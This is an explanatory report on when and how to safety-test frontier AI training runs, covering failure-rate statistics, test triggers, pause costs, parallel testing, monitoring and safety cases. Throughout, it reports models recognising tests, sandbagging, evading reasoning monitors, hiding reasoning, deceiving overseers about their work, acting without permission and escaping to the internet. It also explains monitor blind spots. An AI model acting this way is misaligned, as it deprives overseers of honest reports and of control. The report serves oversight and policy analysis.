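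If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, testers can put an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. With 3,000 clean runs the bound falls to 0.1%, but with only 30 it is nearly 10%, so a report that a model "never" misbehaved means little without the number of runs. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, and testers then need about 470 runs in total to get back to 1%.

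More computers can shorten this part of the work. If every run took 15 hours, like the median attempt on AISI's network, and 100 could run at once, 300 runs would take about two days and 3,000 would take nearly 19 days. With 1,000 running at once, the 3,000 runs would also take about two days.

Even a 0.1% bound on the failure rate may be too weak for a model in heavy use, because it allows up to 1,000 failures over a million tasks. The bound also applies only to situations like the ones in the test. The model may fail at a very different rate in another scenario, so 300 varied tasks can be more informative than 3,000 runs of one task, although the formula gives the repeated runs a tighter bound.

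Capability evaluations need fewer runs to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one, because a single working attack is enough to prove the ability. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of AISI's attempts on that network, which implies a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. Twelve failures would still have been consistent with a success rate of up to 22%, and a better-prepared version of the model might do better. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do.

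### When a model recognises the test

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere, an assumption that is getting weaker. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Thezvi thinks the older model was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it in its reasoning.

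Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but fails with probability *p* whenever it takes the situation for real. Testers then observe a failure rate of (1 − *r*)*p*, and *n* runs without a failure give an upper bound on *p* of 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). If the model recognises 90% of its tests, 300 clean runs bound *p* at 10%, compared with 1% if it recognised none, and testers need 3,000 clean runs to get the bound back to 1%. If it recognises every test, clean runs put no bound on *p*, however many there are.

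Testers do not know *r*. They can estimate it by looking for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, in at least some tests. The estimate of *r* is therefore likely to be too low when it matters most.

A model that believes it is being tested may behave worse as well as better, so a test can make it look either more dangerous or safer than it is. In Anthropic's summer incidents, models may have attacked real systems because they still believed they were in a simulation. In a capability evaluation, a model that recognises the test might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework offers two responses: finding a test method that overcomes the sandbagging, or assuming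 a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. A successful attack is still good evidence of ability, whatever the model believed at the time.

Tests can miss rare misconduct even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objects that a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so seldom that none happens during testing but some happen in use. The arithmetic supports this objection. If a model acts on such a plan once in 100,000 runs, 3,000 test runs have only a 3% chance of catching it. Clean results are good evidence against frequent misbehaviour, but a developer also needs containment and monitoring to guard against rare misbehaviour.

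Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated traffic from the company's own use of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's September guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such a threshold is sensible in principle, but it depends on measuring *r*, which is difficult, and a model that has stopped mentioning tests in its reasoning would pass.

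### Compute triggers and a 100-day run

Early company policies tied the timing of tests to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute grows ninefold. OpenAI's first framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to 18 December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's former rule, as METR quotes it, called for a comprehensive assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold since the last model assessed this way, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

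If compute accrues evenly over a training run of *T* days and ends at *M* times the previous model's total, a rule that requires a test at every *k*-fold increase puts test number *j* on training day *T*·*k*ʲ/*M*. For *T* = 100 and *M* = 16, tests fall on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 under a twofold rule, and on days 25 and 100 under a fourfold rule. The table adds two rules from other companies and assumes that every test blocks training for 21 days.

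| Rule | Training days on which tests fall due | Tests that interrupt the run | Training ends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold compute (OpenAI, 2023) | 12.5, 25, 50, 100 | 3 | Day 163 |
| Fourfold compute (Anthropic, former rule) | 25, 100 | 1 | Day 121 |
| Sixfold growth, measured by compute (part of Naver's rule) | 37.5 | 1 | Day 121 |
| Six months since the last test (part of Microsoft's rule) | None | 0 | Day 100 |

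The test on day 100 comes after training has finished, so it delays the model's use but not the training run. With that test included, the model would be ready on day 184 under the twofold rule and day 142 under the fourfold rule. If tests ran in parallel with training, the run would end on day 100.

Compute rules put most of their tests early in the run. The twofold rule requires three tests in the first half, when the model is weakest, and none between days 50 and 100. Under the fourfold rule, the model trains for 75 days without a test. Compute grows by the same proportion between tests, which would suit a danger that grew steadily with each doubling. But an ability that appears on day 55 goes unnoticed for 45 days of training, when the model is most likely to be dangerous.

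Small differences in *M* can also change the result. If the run ended at 15 times the previous model's compute, neither rule would require a test at the end, because the run would have stopped just short of the last multiple. A developer using such a rule needs a separate requirement to test the finished model.

Between runs, the pace of progress determines how often a compute rule applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates its definition of faster progress with a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute, which would become about 81-fold if progress doubled in speed. At the ninefold rate, compute doubles every 3.8 months and quadruples every 7.6. At the faster rate, it doubles in under two months. If a test were due at every doubling, a three-week test would take up less than a fifth of the interval at the ninefold rate and more than a third at the faster one.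 OpenAI's framework describes a more extreme case, in which AI research by AI systems shrinks the time between model generations to four weeks. Unless tests also became much faster, developers would then spend most of their time waiting for them.

### Why compute triggers fit reinforcement learning poorly

A compute trigger works best when more computation predictably produces a more capable model. This is roughly true of pretraining, in which a model trains on one task with more and more data. In RL, the gain depends on the tasks, the grading and what the model can already do. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts, many of which teach the model little. A little training on well-chosen tasks can improve hacking ability more than a lot of training on poor ones.

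RL can also be too small a share of total compute to trigger a test. Suppose pretraining uses 90 units of compute and RL uses 10. The RL stage raises the total by only 11%, and doubling that stage would add another 10%. A rule that requires a test whenever total compute doubles or quadruples would therefore not require one during RL, although this is the stage in which the model learns to act on computers. A developer could apply the rule to RL compute alone, but the first doublings would then come within hours of the start and the later ones could be weeks apart.

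Anthropic acknowledged in its former policy that it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and similar improvements, so it measured them in calendar time. Better tools can also make a finished model more capable without extra training.

Alignment also doesn't change in step with compute. Anthropic needed only three days of training to undo the odd habits that Mythos Preview picked up in RL, so the model's behavior changed with far less than a doubling of compute. A compute rule is therefore a poor guide to when a model in RL needs its next test. It is still useful as a backstop in pretraining, because a developer can predict the test dates and an auditor can check them against records of chip use.

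### What current frameworks use instead

Companies have moved towards other triggers for testing, each with its own weakness. Elapsed time is the easiest to check. When METR compared company policies in December 2025, Microsoft was running preliminary tests during and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months to catch improvements made after training. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to test quarterly, or sooner after a sixfold increase in performance. But a fixed interval that seems short for one generation of models can be long for the next, and a 100-day training run could start and finish between tests six months apart.

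Triggers based on measured capability track the danger more closely. Magic, a company that builds coding models, would introduce a full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model scored above 50% on a public programming benchmark. Google DeepMind reassesses the risk when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Such triggers need a quick test that runs often enough to show when the full tests are due, and underperformance on the quick test can delay the full ones.

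Testing between training stages has the advantage of not interrupting a run. OpenAI's safety reviews before internal deployment and before release are tests of this kind. According to Mathur, Amodei wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin training or internal deployment. An assessment before training has to rely on the previous model and the planned safeguards, because the new model doesn't exist yet. Tests triggered by a change of stage also miss changes within a stage. For example, the model that reached the internet in September was partway through RL.

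OpenAI's published framework dates from April 2025, when the company dropped the twofold rule from its testing scope. The framework covers every frontier model intended for release, significant agents that only staff use, and updates with unexpectedly large gains. When forecasts suggest severe danger before release, the company will choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to test, but it has no formula for choosing one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, confirms that the older framework does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds.

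The company was already rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Its November ratings of GPT-6.2 Astra still used the "High" and "Critical" levels. The most important change for training is in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This would require a check during reinforcement learning, the stage that compute rules cover worst. But the principle sets no interval between reviews, so it is unclear how many a long run would need.

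The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets deadlines for publishing analyses rather than tying them to a compute multiple. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed.

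These rules apply to models that Anthropic has deployed, publicly or internally. A model could go through the whole 100-day run between two Risk Reports without triggering either deadline, as long as nobody used it for the company's work. Anthropic may well test such a model anyway, but the timetable does not require it to. The 30-day period starts only when Anthropic reaches its own judgement about the risk, so a slow assessment also delays the deadline.

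The former fourfold rule was more exact, but people still disagreed about what it required. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic complained that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or a fourfold increase had occurred. The critic wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. Another participant replied that the policy already included one. A rule meant to interrupt training needs a date or a measurement that both sides would interpret the same way.

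## What an interruption costs

Developers frequently stop large training runs, usually because a machine has failed, and often restart them within minutes. Stopping and restarting a run is therefore a small part of the cost of a safety pause. Most of the cost builds up each day the run stays paused, as reserved chips sit idle or do less useful work and the finished model falls further behind schedule.

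### Saving and restarting a run

A checkpoint must hold much more than the model's weights. The optimiser, which sets how far to adjust each weight during training, keeps running averages of its past adjustments, and without them the model could learn erratically after a restart. The software also saves its position in the training data and the state of its random-number generators. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight, so a hypothetical model with a trillion weights would need about 14 terabytes for each one. The machines write their parts of the checkpoint at the same time, which keeps the delay short.

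To restart, the software assigns the job to working machines, which load their parts of the checkpoint and reconnect with one another. Training then repeats any steps completed after the checkpoint was saved. Engineers watch the model's prediction error to check that it follows the same curve as before the interruption.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is old for this field, but it gives unusually full counts of how often training stops. In 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the run stopped 466 times, or more than eight times a day. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or changes to the run. About 78% of the 419 unexpected stops had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Staff had to intervene substantially only three times, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*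 (2025), from the owner of TikTok, reports that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent 97% of its time on useful training. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published such counts for their own runs.

How often to save depends on how often the run fails and how long each save takes. If writing a checkpoint holds up training for *c* minutes and failures come every *M* minutes on average, saving every *t* minutes takes up a fraction *c*/*t* of the time. Repeated work takes up about *t*/(2*M*), because on average a failure comes halfway between two saves. The total time lost is smallest when *t* = √(2*cM*). Meta's unexpected stops came about every 186 minutes, so if we assume a save took one minute, the best interval would be about 19 minutes. After an average failure, the run would have to restart and repeat about ten minutes of training.

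A planned pause wastes even less, because engineers can save just before they stop. If they have to stop at once after an alarm, they lose the minutes of training since the last save, as they would in a hardware failure. They lose much more if they decide the model learned something bad and go back to an older checkpoint. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and lost three days of training.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to restart

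Pretraining uses a fixed dataset, so engineers can resume it with little more than a checkpoint. In RL, much of the run exists outside the model, and saving the weights does not preserve it. Some machines generate attempts while others adjust the weights, and thousands of separate environments hold the files, programs and web pages that the model is working on. Graders score the attempts, often by running code or consulting another model.

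When an RL run stops, many of the model's attempts at tasks are unfinished. Engineers can try to restore each environment exactly, which is difficult if the model had a program running or a connection open. If they discard the unfinished attempts, they waste computation and may skew the training. For example, if half the tasks take one hour, half take ten, and all start together, stopping after five hours leaves only the short tasks finished. A model trained only on the finished attempts would learn nothing from the long tasks.

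A safety pause often changes the training environments as well. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could resume some research jobs under its new controls, but others needed further changes first. If engineers remove a search tool that a model has been training with, the model's scores may fall, and the engineers have to work out whether the cause is the missing tool, a bug in the new sandbox or the model itself. Staff also need to find and remove any tasks that have become impossible before restarting.

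Most of this work can happen during the pause, so it may lengthen the pause without adding much to the cost of the restart.

### A formula for the cost

A simple formula separates the cost of stopping from the cost of delay:

cost = *d*(*uK* + *V*) + *R*

Here *d* is the number of days paused, *K* is the daily cost of the compute reserved for the run, and *u* is the share of that compute the company cannot use for anything else. *V* is the value lost for each day the finished model is delayed, and *R* is the cost of restarting.

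Anthropic's prospectus provides a basis for estimating *K*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month under its agreements with SpaceXAI once all the capacity has arrived, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is about $100 million a day, but Anthropic does not say how much of the capacity is for training and how much is for serving customers. If we assume that a training run uses 30% of the capacity, *K* is about $30 million a day.

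This figure is probably too high for a run in mid-2026. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of the year at $8.95 billion, or about $49 million a day for the whole company. A run at $30 million a day would have taken up three-fifths of that. The figure is more plausible for a run that starts in 2027.

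Suppose the run pauses for 14 days and the restart wastes four hours of its compute, so *R* is $5 million. The table gives the total cost for different assumed values of *u* and *V*.

| Share of compute wasted (*u*) | *V* = $0 a day | *V* = $20 million a day | *V* = $100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $285 million | $1,405 million |
| 0.25 | $110 million | $390 million | $1,510 million |
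| 1 | $425 million | $705 million | $1,825 million |

The same two-week pause costs anywhere from $5 million to $1.8 billion. The restart is a small share of that cost unless both *u* and *V* are close to zero. Even going back three days to an older checkpoint would add only $90 million. When *V* is much larger than *K*, *u* also has little effect on the total, since finding other work for every chip saves at most *K* a day.

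The size of *u* depends on how long the pause lasts and what caused it. A pause of a few hours leaves little time to move other jobs onto the chips, so *u* is close to 1. Over several weeks, a company with more demand than capacity can use many of the chips to serve customers. That is harder if they are in a restricted cluster like the ones Mathur says Anthropic has set up for its most sensitive models. *u* also stays high when the problem is the research environment. OpenAI's July ban on tool use, for example, also stopped much of the work that might have used the idle chips.

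The company can't save *K* by pausing, because it has usually committed to the spending already. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years in advance. The company instead loses the work its chips would have done. If they move to work that is half as valuable, it has in effect wasted half of them. *u* should therefore measure lost value, which can be well above zero even when every chip is busy.

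*V* is the hardest to estimate. Customers keep paying for the old model during a delay, so the company loses only what the new one would have added. A report that appeared beside EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. Subtracting first-half revenue of $16.3 billion leaves about $184 million a day for the third quarter. At that level, a *V* of $20 million means the new model would raise revenue by about 11%, and a *V* of $100 million by about 54%. Both values overstate the lost profit, because serving the new model also costs money. Computing and infrastructure took up 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year.

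*V* also varies from day to day. The first few days of a pause may cost nothing if the model would have had to wait for a release review anyway. A day's delay just after a rival releases a better model may cost far more than average.

The formula also assumes that every day of pause delays the model by a full day. A company can lose less time by using the pause for work it would otherwise have done later. Suppose that experiments during a 42-day delay save 14 days afterwards. The model is 28 days late, and at *V* = $20 million the cost of lateness falls from $840 million to $560 million.

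Postponing a run has some advantages over interrupting one. Nothing has to be restarted, and a company that plans ahead can find other uses for the chips. Anthropic's delay from November to January may have had a further advantage, because more of the SpaceXAI capacity should be available in January. A larger cluster could make up some of the lost weeks, although Anthropic has not said whether this affected its decision.

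### Pausing compared with continuous monitoring

A company can also use compute to monitor a run instead of stopping it. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, and noted that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. Over 100 days, that comes to 20 days of the monitored compute. A 14-day pause with *u* = 0.25 wastes only 3.5 days of compute, which monitoring would use in 17.5 days, but the pause can also delay the model by two weeks.

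The 20% applies to only part of training compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gave the right basis for the figure but then described it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster", which is much more. OpenAI requires the monitoring only where its most capable models use tools, so pretraining without tools is excluded. In an RL run, the percentage applies only to generating the attempts, not to adjusting the weights afterwards.

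In the example run, suppose that generating attempts takes 60% of the compute. Monitoring then costs 12% of *K*, which is $3.6 million a day or $360 million over 100 days. That is more than three times the cost of the 14-day pause if lateness costs nothing, and slightly less than the cost of the pause if *V* is $20 million. If the company takes the chips for monitoring from the run, the run also lasts about 12 days longer. If it adds chips instead, the run can finish on time.

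The overhead is an even smaller percentage of the company's total compute. Assuming monitored inference made up a fifth of that total, the overhead would be 4%. OpenAI did not disclose the real share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot convert the 20% into dollars. A spokesperson told The Register that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

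A company training a powerful model may need both monitoring and stops, though comparing their costs is useful for budgeting. Good monitoring makes short, targeted stops possible. Stopping the example run for three hours after an alert, with every chip idle, would cost about $11 million at *V* = $20 million, including $5 million for the restart. A company can afford to stop first and investigate afterwards if false alarms are rare, but one false alarm a day would cost more than $1.1 billion over 100 days.

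### Staff and smaller runs

A pause frees chips and also the people who were running the training, many of whom have skills that safety work needs. RL engineers know how the environments and graders work, so they can look for tasks that reward cheating. Staff who maintain the software that serves models to users can add classifiers to it. Pretraining engineers can move jobs to more secure clusters and improve the data. Mathur reports that the dozens of employees Anthropic had reassigned by November came mainly from these three groups.

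Reassignment helps most when work is slow because too few people are doing it. Anthropic's staff could not keep up with the flagged problems in its RL environments that spring, and more reviewers could have shortened the queue. Reassignment helps less with research questions such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions, where newcomers take months to become useful and need experienced colleagues to teach them. Six weeks is enough to move jobs and fix known faults, but it is a short time for alignment research.

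Salaries are a small part of the cost. If 150 people each cost an assumed $1 million a year, six weeks of their time comes to about $17 million, or a few hours more than half a day of *K*. The company's larger loss is the capability research they would have done. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argued that moving so many researchers to safety work is costly even apart from the delay. If they stay in their new jobs after January, that cost will continue after training restarts.

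A company gets more from a pause if it decides beforehand who will do what. In an early version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training". The company would use the time for security and other safety measures, while its partners kept access to existing models. Without such a plan, managers have to find work for hundreds of people at short notice, and they may face pressure to restart before the safety work is done.

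Capabilities research can also continue in smaller runs, which carry less risk because they use fewer chips and usually involve weaker models. Developers need these runs anyway to choose the settings for a large run. Some serve safety directly, as OpenAI's did in August.

In a note to his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Because of that research, the next large run may start with better methods and produce a more capable model than the one the company postponed. Safety work done during the pause therefore has to be good enough for the stronger model.

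### What the companies disclosed

Neither company has published a figure for what any of its 2026 pauses cost in idle chips, engineering work or lost revenue. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Revenue in the following months would therefore be a poor measure of the cost.

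Outside experts told Fortune in August that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. This is the closest available dollar figure, but it does not include the cost of the pause. Even $15 million would pay for only about three and a half hours of Anthropic's full SpaceXAI capacity.

Anthropic had to tell investors more, but it did not quantify the risks it described. Besides warning about pauses, Anthropic said in its prospectus, according to EconoTimes, that safety measures in general might slow growth and that its directors' duty to consider the public benefit might conflict with its financial performance. It put the cost of training a frontier model at "many millions of dollars", which is too vague to give a value for *K*.

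Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but again he gave no figure. In October he was a little more specific about an earlier delay, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, though he measured the loss in time rather than money. The technology blog Tech Trenches quotes him as writing that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

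The length of the delay to January is also uncertain. Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With no restart to pay for and every chip in use elsewhere, each extra week would cost $140 million at *V* = $20 million.

The stock market does not give a usable estimate either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches concluded that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost, but it also reported that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Investors had also read about a pretraining delay in the prospectus a month earlier, so the share price may already have reflected it.

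## Testing while training continues

A developer has four main ways to gather safety evidence without stopping a run. It can test checkpoints while training continues, try its methods in a smaller run first, forecast the new model's abilities from earlier models, or monitor the run and stop it only if something goes wrong. All four usually cost less than stopping the run completely, but each misses different dangers.

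### Parallel tests on checkpoints

A parallel test can use the same tasks, experts and checkpoint as a blocking test, but the developer will have trained the model further by the time the result arrives. Suppose testers take a checkpoint on day 50 of a 100-day run and report 21 days later, on day 71. If compute accrues evenly, the model has by then had 71/50 = 1.42 times as much training as the version they tested. For a checkpoint from day *s* and a test of *t* days, the ratio is 1 + *t*/*s*. A 21-day test therefore gives a ratio of 1.84 for a checkpoint from day 25 and 1.28 for one from day 75.

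How much a model can change in that gap depends on how suddenly abilities appear. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which discusses the company's 2023 policy, gives in-context learning as an example. This ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The assessment argues that something else could change the risk over a threefold increase or less. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.42-fold increase is just over a fifth of a fivefold one, so an ability that emerged at the same pace as in-context learning would change noticeably but not completely. An ability that appeared faster could go from absent to dangerous before the testers reported.

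The gap can be much wider in RL. If testers take a checkpoint on the fifth day of RL and need 21 days, the model will have had 5.2 times as much RL as that checkpoint by the time they report, even if its total compute has barely grown.

Testers can narrow the gap by running quick automated tests on the newest checkpoint while the slow tests continue on the older one. If the quick scores have hardly moved, the slow tests' result probably still applies to the newest checkpoint. A developer can also set a margin in advance for how much further training a result will cover. A safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows additional training worth 10% of pretraining compute, after which the developer must write a new case. A similar 10% margin on the day-50 checkpoint would run out on day 55, 16 days before the result arrived. The developer would need a margin of at least 42%, with evidence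 that the model stays safe across all of it.

Outside groups can also test a model while it trains. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR look for misaligned behaviour in its largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to thezvi, METR can sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and monitoring records. This lets it see how the model's behaviour changed during the run, which a test of the finished model cannot show. The scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed, and under the terms thezvi describes, METR has no power to delay training.

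### When a parallel test is better

The choice between the two methods depends on three quantities. Let *V* be the value of a day of the run, *q* the chance that the test result forces the company to discard the work done since the checkpoint, and *h* the expected harm from each further day of untested training. For a test of *t* days:

blocking test: cost = *tV*

parallel test: cost = *qtV* + *ht*

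The parallel test is cheaper when *qtV* + *ht* is less than *tV*, that is, when (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *h*. The length of the test, *t*, cancels out, so a longer test increases the difference in cost between the methods without changing which is cheaper.

*V* has to include everything the company loses when it loses a day of the run. Using the values assumed earlier, that is $30 million of compute and $20 million because the model is finished later, or $50 million in total. The table compares the two methods for a 21-day test, with assumed values of *q* and *h*.

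| Assumed situation | *q* | *h* per day | Blocking test | Parallel test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without tools | 5% | $0.5 million | $1,050 million | $63 million |
| RL with strong containment | 20% | $10 million | $1,050 million | $420 million |
| RL with doubtful containment | 20% | $60 million | $1,050 million | $1,470 million |

During pretraining without tools, the model takes no actions, so continuing to train adds little danger. Thieves could steal the weights, but a pause would not remove that risk because the weights already exist. In RL with tools, the model can damage other people's systems while the testers are still working, and restoring an earlier checkpoint would not repair that damage. The last two rows of the table differ only in *h*, and that difference reverses the answer.

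The simple formula assigns the same cost to a day of waiting as to a day of discarded work, but waiting costs less if the company uses most of its chips for other work during a pause. If a quarter of the compute is wasted, a day of waiting costs $27.5 million, while a day of discarded training still costs $50 million. At *q* = 20%, the parallel test is then better only if *h* is below $17.5 million a day, compared with $40 million under the simple formula.

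A bad result may also cost less than the formula assumes, because engineers can sometimes repair the current model and keep the later work. It may cost more if the company has already used the model to produce data for other models.

The formula also treats the two results as equally useful, although only a blocking test describes the current model. This advantage ends when training resumes and the model changes.

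The hardest quantity to estimate is *h*. It should include only the harm that further training adds, including losses to outsiders that the company may not have to pay for. It should exclude harm the model does during the test itself, as happened in July. At the $40 million limit, if the only serious danger is an incident costing $10 billion, the parallel test is better when the daily chance of one is below 0.4%. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the daily chance has to be below one in 25,000. Under the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 75,000 days of training without such an event to establish this from experience alone. It therefore can't measure *h* for the worst dangers and has to judge it from the quality of its containment.

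### Trial runs before a large run

A company can instead train a smaller model, or train the same model for a shorter time, before committing to the large run, as OpenAI did in August. These runs can show whether a new grader rewards cheating, whether an environment contains impossible tasks, and whether the monitors raise an alarm when they should. Correcting a grader is also far easier before it has influenced ten weeks of training.

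Small trial runs give weaker evidence about containment. If a small model stays inside its sandbox, it may only lack the skill to escape. Starting the trial from the same base model as the large run helps, because the model then begins with the same skills. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes and every service a model could access during training, once staff have analysed whether this is safe. This tests the barriers against a model similar to the one they must contain.

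Like short tests, trial runs miss rare events because they contain fewer attempts. Suppose a model tries to escape once in a million tasks. A trial run of 100,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of including such an attempt, while a full run of 10 million tasks would include about ten. A model may also learn a trick only after weeks of reward, after a short trial has ended. OpenAI did smaller runs before the escape of 20 September, but either they did not expose the configuration error behind it or the error arose later.

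A trial run does not interrupt training, though it can postpone the start. The delay is small if the developer needed the trial anyway.

### Forecasts from earlier models

Forecasts cost the least and can be made before the new model exists. Researchers plot the scores of earlier models against effective compute, fit a curve and extend it to the planned run. Suppose three models scored 20%, 35% and 50% on a hacking test, each with twice the effective compute of the one before. A straight line predicts 65% after the next doubling. If similar forecasts have been wrong by up to 10 points, the developer should plan for a score as high as 75%. If its rules require stronger safeguards from 70%, it should have them ready before training starts.

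Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is relatively easy to forecast because it tends to improve smoothly as compute grows. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity changed over time and proposes using it with other tests to judge when a model reaches a safety threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Better prediction of text makes many skills more likely, but developers cannot use it to predict when a model will be able to carry out a complete attack. Test scores can also mislead, because a series of zeros has no trend to extend. Expert predictions can fail as well, as AISI's did for its simulated network.

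Alignment is even harder to forecast. GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra, was more deceptive than the earlier model about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Anyone extending the trend from GPT-6 Astra, which had behaved well in OpenAI's published simulations, would have expected an improvement.

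A forecast is therefore better evidence for adding safeguards than for omitting a test. The developer spends money on unnecessary protection if the predicted danger does not appear, but it is left training an unprotected model if a reassuring forecast is wrong.

### Monitoring with a rule for stopping

The main advantage of monitoring is that it shows what the current model is doing in its real training environment, whereas the other methods rely on an older checkpoint, a smaller run or an earlier model. Monitors that check one action at a time can miss a harmful plan made of steps that each look harmless, so OpenAI has built a monitor for long tasks that reviews everything the model has done so far and can pause the session.

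Monitoring cannot reveal a dangerous ability that the model has not used, so it doesn't replace capability evaluations. It also depends on the model's reasoning remaining informative. If graders penalise suspicious thoughts, a model may learn to stop writing them down while behaving as before. OpenAI's guidelines therefore advise against showing automated graders the step-by-step reasoning. During training, OpenAI also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A sharp fall in that measure would be a reason to stop training, even if the monitors had found no unsafe behaviour.

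Detection reduces harm only if someone or something then stops the model. Under OpenAI's August rules, the system was meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then had 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alert before the rules required a pause, so a dangerous action could continue for about an hour. On 20 September the monitors detected the escape within 15 minutes, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Most of the exposure therefore came during the 2.5 hours it then took to stop the run.

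Eight days later, OpenAI published guidelines under which a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This covers alerts that arrive at night or go to the wrong person. But it would not have stopped the September run, because someone had acknowledged the alert. A stronger rule would stop the run unless staff showed by the deadline that the alert was false.

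By November, OpenAI had a system that pages security staff and automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI has also built a central control that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This control is part of the systems that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a working off switch.

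At that speed, most of the remaining delay is in detection. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem. If each agent took one action every five seconds, a group that size would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds, 1.8 million in 15 minutes and 18 million in 2.5 hours. Faster detection would now prevent more harm than a faster switch. Even quick detection is too late for actions that cause immediate damage, so the developer has to rely on containment for those.

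Monitoring and automatic stopping lower *h*, which also affects the choice between blocking and parallel tests. In the third row of the table, cutting *h* from $60 million to $10 million a day would make the parallel test cheaper. Monitoring uses extra compute, but its main limitation is that it lowers *h* only for the kinds of misconduct it can detect.

### Safety cases for RL runs

OpenAI's September guidelines combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, which staff should complete before starting or continuing a frontier RL run. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the conditions under which it applies, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence. Reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

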